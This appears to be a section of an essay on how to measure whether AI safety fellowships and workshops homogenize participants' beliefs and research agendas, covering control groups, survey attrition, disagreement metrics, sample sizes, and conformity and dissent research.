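A lottery has drawbacks. Keys explains in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that CFAR ran a small randomized trial in 2012 but had no control group for its 2014–15 workshops, because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. This objection is weaker for a program that already rejects most of its applicants. Such a program would give up choosing between its 30th and 60th best applicants, but if its staff are like grant reviewers, they probably can't rank those people reliably anyway. Some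 applicants who lose the lottery will attend another residency. They should stay in the comparison group, since removing them would undo the randomization, but keeping them will make the program's effect look smaller.

CFAR's study also shows how hard it is to reach people a year later. Of the 196 people who answered before a workshop, 135 answered the follow-up. Keys kept contacting people from the last two workshops until 88 percent had replied, and that group's average improvement matched the whole sample's. Missing answers could distort a measure of spread more than an average, because someone who left the field in disgust is likely to disagree with other alumni and unlikely to reply. Missing a few such people would make alumni look more alike than they are.

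Keys also worried that a workshop may teach people which answers are desirable. By the last week of a residency, participants know which estimates of the risk their housemates respect. Keeping answers private reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Public records can make up for some of the missing survey responses about participants' choice of agenda. When AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research to assess its impact, only about 10 percent of participants answered the survey, and 4 of the 24 respondents (17 percent) called the camp pivotal in starting their alignment work. Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants and judged that the camp had plausibly changed the direction of 7.9 percent of them, about half the survey's figure. A program could likewise classify the papers that its lottery winners and losers later write, whether or not they answer its surveys.

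### Why exit surveys can't answer the question

Most programs ask participants at the end how much they enjoyed or valued the experience. These ratings don't measure whether participants came to think alike, because people can enjoy a month whether they ended up agreeing or kept arguing.

Asking participants whether they changed their minds is better, but it doesn't show whether their views became more alike. The Machine Learning Safety Scholars program was an online summer course for undergraduates. Its project manager, Thomas Woodside, reports that 44 of its 63 graduates said the course had made AI safety seem more important to them, and one said it had made it seem less important. The class probably became more alike if those 44 were the least worried students at the start, but moved further apart if they were already the most worried. The exit survey would give the same result in both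 cases. It also missed the 41 students who dropped out. Woodside later thought the course should have included more counterarguments.

Woodside's way of tracking who completed an anonymous survey is worth copying. Students had to confirm on a separate, named form that they had completed the survey before they received their final stipend, and all 63 graduates answered.

### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after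 the event.

The main question was how likely AI would be to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. People who knew the least about the subject changed their answers the most.

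| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is clear evidence that the average estimate rose, but not that participants' estimates converged. Kestin and Soares don't report standard deviations. They do report that people with different levels of familiarity began with similar estimates, so the event opened a gap between newcomers and experts. If the four groups had started from the same average, that gap would have added about 26 to the variance. With a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a variance of 625, total variance could have grown by about 4 percent even as the average rose. It could also have fallen if people within each group moved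 closer together.

The lack of a control group matters less here than it would in a residency, because AI news is unlikely to change many minds in an hour but could easily do so in three months. Still, people may answer differently because they are taking the survey a second time, or because they have just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker. Surveying a group before and after an unrelated talk would show the effect of answering twice. Randomly assigning another audience to hear a skeptic would show whether people respond to these particular arguments or move toward whoever is speaking.

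The difference between newcomers and experts is also less certain than it looks. People rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and those surprised by the talk might have underestimated it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they left early because they were unconvinced, the reported rise is too large. Nobody checked later whether the change lasted. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study themselves.

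### Putting a number on disagreement

For numerical answers, the obvious measure is the standard deviation before and after. It has a drawback with percentages, because answers bunch together as they approach 0 or 100. Converting each percentage to log odds avoids this:

**log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))**

Log odds can also help separate the effect of shared evidence from that of averaging. When the five imaginary participants all read the same strong evidence, their log odds all rose by the same amount, so the spread stayed at 1.41 even though it fell in percentage points. When they lived with the mentor at 70 percent, the spread in log odds fell to 0.53. Real people disagree about how strong the evidence is, so the distinction won't be this clear. A survey would also have to limit answers to between, say, 1 and 99 percent, because the log odds of 0 and 100 percent are infinite.

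The comparison group shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. If the spread of beliefs falls by 20 percent among participants and by 10 percent among applicants who lost the lottery, the program reduced disagreement by about 11 percent, since 0.8 ÷ 0.9 is 0.89.

Agendas need the measure suggested at the start, the chance that two different people picked at random prefer different agendas. If *nᵢ* of *N* people choose agenda *i*, it is:

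**D = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) ÷ (N(N − 1))**

Suppose 30 fellows arrive with preferences split 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 among five agendas, which gives a *D* of 78 percent. If they leave split 18, 6, 4, 2 and 0, *D* falls to 60 percent. *D* depends on what counts as a separate agenda, as Hubinger's dispute with Wentworth showed, so researchers should fix the list before the first survey. They should also calculate *D* within each stream, across each cohort and across all the cohorts they study.

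### Why one cohort is too small

A small group's standard deviation can change a good deal by luck. If answers are normally distributed, the number of people needed to detect a fall in spread is roughly:

**n ≈ 1 + 7.85(1 − r²) ÷ (ln(1 − f))²**

Here *f* is the size of the fall, so 0.2 means 20 percent, and *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. When comparing two separate groups, *r* is 0 and *n* is the number of people in each. With the constant set at 7.85, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall (its *power*) and a 5 percent chance of reporting a change in either direction when there is none.

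| Fall in standard deviation | People in each of two separate groups | People measured twice, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 708 | 362 |
| 20% | 159 | 81 |
| 30% | 63 | 32 |

With 26 people measured twice, as in ARENA's eighth run, a study could reliably detect only a fall of about a third in the spread of beliefs. MATS's planned summer cohort of 120 would be large enough for a before-and-after comparison, but that can't separate the program's effect from the effect of the news. A study that admitted applicants by lottery would need about 160 people in each group, or roughly six cohorts of ARENA's size and as many people who missed out. Measuring both groups twice hardly reduces that number when the correlation between the two measurements is 0.7, because the comparison group's change is also uncertain.

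Even these figures are optimistic. If a few people give extreme answers, the study could easily need twice as many participants. Housemates also influence one another, so 160 people from six houses provide less information than 160 people from sixty houses. For testing whether cohorts drift apart from each other, the relevant sample size is the number of cohorts, and six is very few.

Programs would therefore have to pool their data, which they can do only if they ask the same questions at the same stages. They should also announce their main question in advance. If they test 20 questions at the 5 percent level, about one will appear to show an effect by chance.

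### Writing views down first

Some changes are easy enough to try before anyone has results from such a study. For example, a program could have participants write down what they think before they discuss it. In the 1950s, Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, used a version of Asch's line test in which students had 24 chances to agree with a group's wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the group agreed 7.08 times on average, compared with 1.67 times for students who had first written their own answer on a sheet of paper that they knew nobody would collect.

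Writing down an answer seems to reduce conformity more when the record is permanent. In a version of the experiment where students couldn't see one another, those who wrote nothing followed the group an average of 5.92 times. Those who wrote their answers on a pad and then erased them did so 3.90 times, and those who wrote on paper did so 1.37 times. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students treated the paper as something others might see. They also found that promising theater tickets to the most accurate groups raised the average from 5.92 to 12.47, so a permanent record may be most useful in cohorts that think of themselves as teams.

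Writing takes perhaps half an hour, but it could make people stubborn. The students' first judgments of the lines were usually right, but a newcomer's first view of alignment may well be wrong. The Delphi method tries to deal with this. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015) describes how people first judge independently, and a moderator then shares everyone's judgments and reasons anonymously for the group to consider. Participants should find it easier to change their minds if they expect to revise their answers.

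ScienceAlert reports an experiment in which groups that mainly exchanged their initial guesses were less accurate than groups that broke a question into parts and reasoned through them together. A program that collects forecasts could make the same mistake if it spends the session comparing the numbers instead of discussing the reasons behind them.

Participants write down their views in the first survey, which may preserve their disagreements and make the program look less homogenizing than it normally is. Researchers could check this by giving a random half of each group only the final survey.

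### Recruiting people who disagree

Disagreement can improve a group's decisions even if every member starts out wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. In 116 of the groups, each member had only part of the information, and the best candidate stood out only if the members combined what they knew. When all three initially favored the same wrong candidate, 7 percent of groups chose the best one. That rose to 26 percent when they favored different wrong candidates, and to 62 percent when one member already favored the best one.

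The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those that agreed. The members of one agreeing group announced their preferences and stopped. A lone dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split, so a stream may not need many dissenters. A 1985 experiment found no benefit from disagreement, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think its method didn't reliably make people disagree.

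They also point to research suggesting that differences in background help mainly when they lead to disagreement. Recruiting an epidemiologist and a physicist may therefore achieve little if both learned about AI safety from the same forum. It seems safer to advertise where people are likely to hold different views than to ask applicants what they think and select for variety, since applicants would soon learn which opinions were scarce. Recruiting from those places requires more teaching, as PIBBSS found when fellows without a machine learning background took on machine learning projects.

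### A second mentor

The model with five participants gives a rough idea of the effect of a second mentor. Suppose one mentor is at 70 percent and the other at 10, and participants split the mentor's weight of 0.2 equally between them. The average ends at about 33 percent, close to where it began, but the standard deviation still halves to 12.7 points, as it did with one mentor. Two mentors who disagree can therefore keep a cohort's average from moving far while its members' beliefs still converge.

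More disagreement remains if participants choose between the mentors. If the three least worried people follow the mentor at 10 percent and the other two follow the mentor at 70 percent, the standard deviation falls only to about 18. MATS works roughly this way, since mentors and fellows pick each other. But each participant then hears mostly from a mentor who already agrees with them.

No experiment seems to have tested the effect of giving fellows a second mentor in a residency. The closest evidence is the study of researchers who did better after combining the expertise of two mentors, but those researchers chose their own mentors. A second mentor also takes up senior researchers' scarce time and may give contradictory advice. Having two mentors will probably not help if both come from the same organization, or if only one of them writes the fellow's reference.

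### Critics who mean it

An organizer who wants more criticism might appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group favors, but a person who sincerely disagrees is more effective. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read a dissenter's arguments. Some believed the dissenter was sincere, and others believed the experimenter had assigned the role. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from that belief.

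Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of sincere dissenters and devil's advocates, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. Their own experiment compared the number and quality of solutions people produced. A sincere dissenter did better than a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, and also better than one whom the group knew to agree with the assigned position. The second result suggests that assigning the role weakens even a real disagreement.

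*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes a similar result from an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favorite option. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which assigned critics struggled to argue for things they didn't believe. It also notes that constantly playing the antagonist can strain relationships. That strain is a bigger problem in a residential program, because the critic lives with the other participants.

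An assigned critic may still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found such techniques improve group decisions. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) found that groups were less likely to keep putting money into a losing option when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role makes it easier for people who already disagree to speak up.

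An AI system could take the role without damaging any friendships. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 groups, each with three people in senior roles and a junior member who disagreed with them. When an AI system regularly raised its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another condition, the junior could also send objections privately for the AI system to reword and post as its own. Juniors then took part more, but felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues warn that a system like this may lead groups to discount human dissent.

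Programs would do better to bring in people who really disagree, as MATS did when it invited speakers with opposing views on alignment. A researcher who thinks a stream's agenda is hopeless could spend a few days with its fellows. The program would have to pay the researcher a fee, and the visit would be somewhat awkward. It will fail if the organizers pick a critic who is easy to refute. Organizers shouldn't use the private survey to find dissenters in the cohort, because fellows would stop answering it honestly.

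### Outside ties and time apart

The case for outside ties is mostly indirect, resting on the New Delhi result that neighbors didn't affect well-connected teams and on Newcomb's idea of reference groups. A program could encourage fellows to keep a collaborator outside AI safety, or pay for a former colleague to visit halfway through. Fellows would then have less time for one another, which matters because many come partly to make connections. Outside ties can also shield fellows from good arguments as well as bad ones, and they add little variety if friends at home read the same forums.

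Breaks from contact have better experimental support because occasional contact worked well in the route-finding task, but fellows can't measure a proposal as easily as a route. Two weeks of separate work would take up half of a four-week course, and some beginners would waste that time on an idea that a housemate could have quickly corrected. The break also has no effect if everyone keeps talking online.

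A program could test several of these changes without turning anyone away by randomly choosing which streams get a second mentor or a period of separate work. A cohort of 30 is too small to test six changes at once, and evaluating even one would require pooling several cohorts. Having participants write down their views is the easiest change to start with, since the program has to collect those answers for its first survey anyway.
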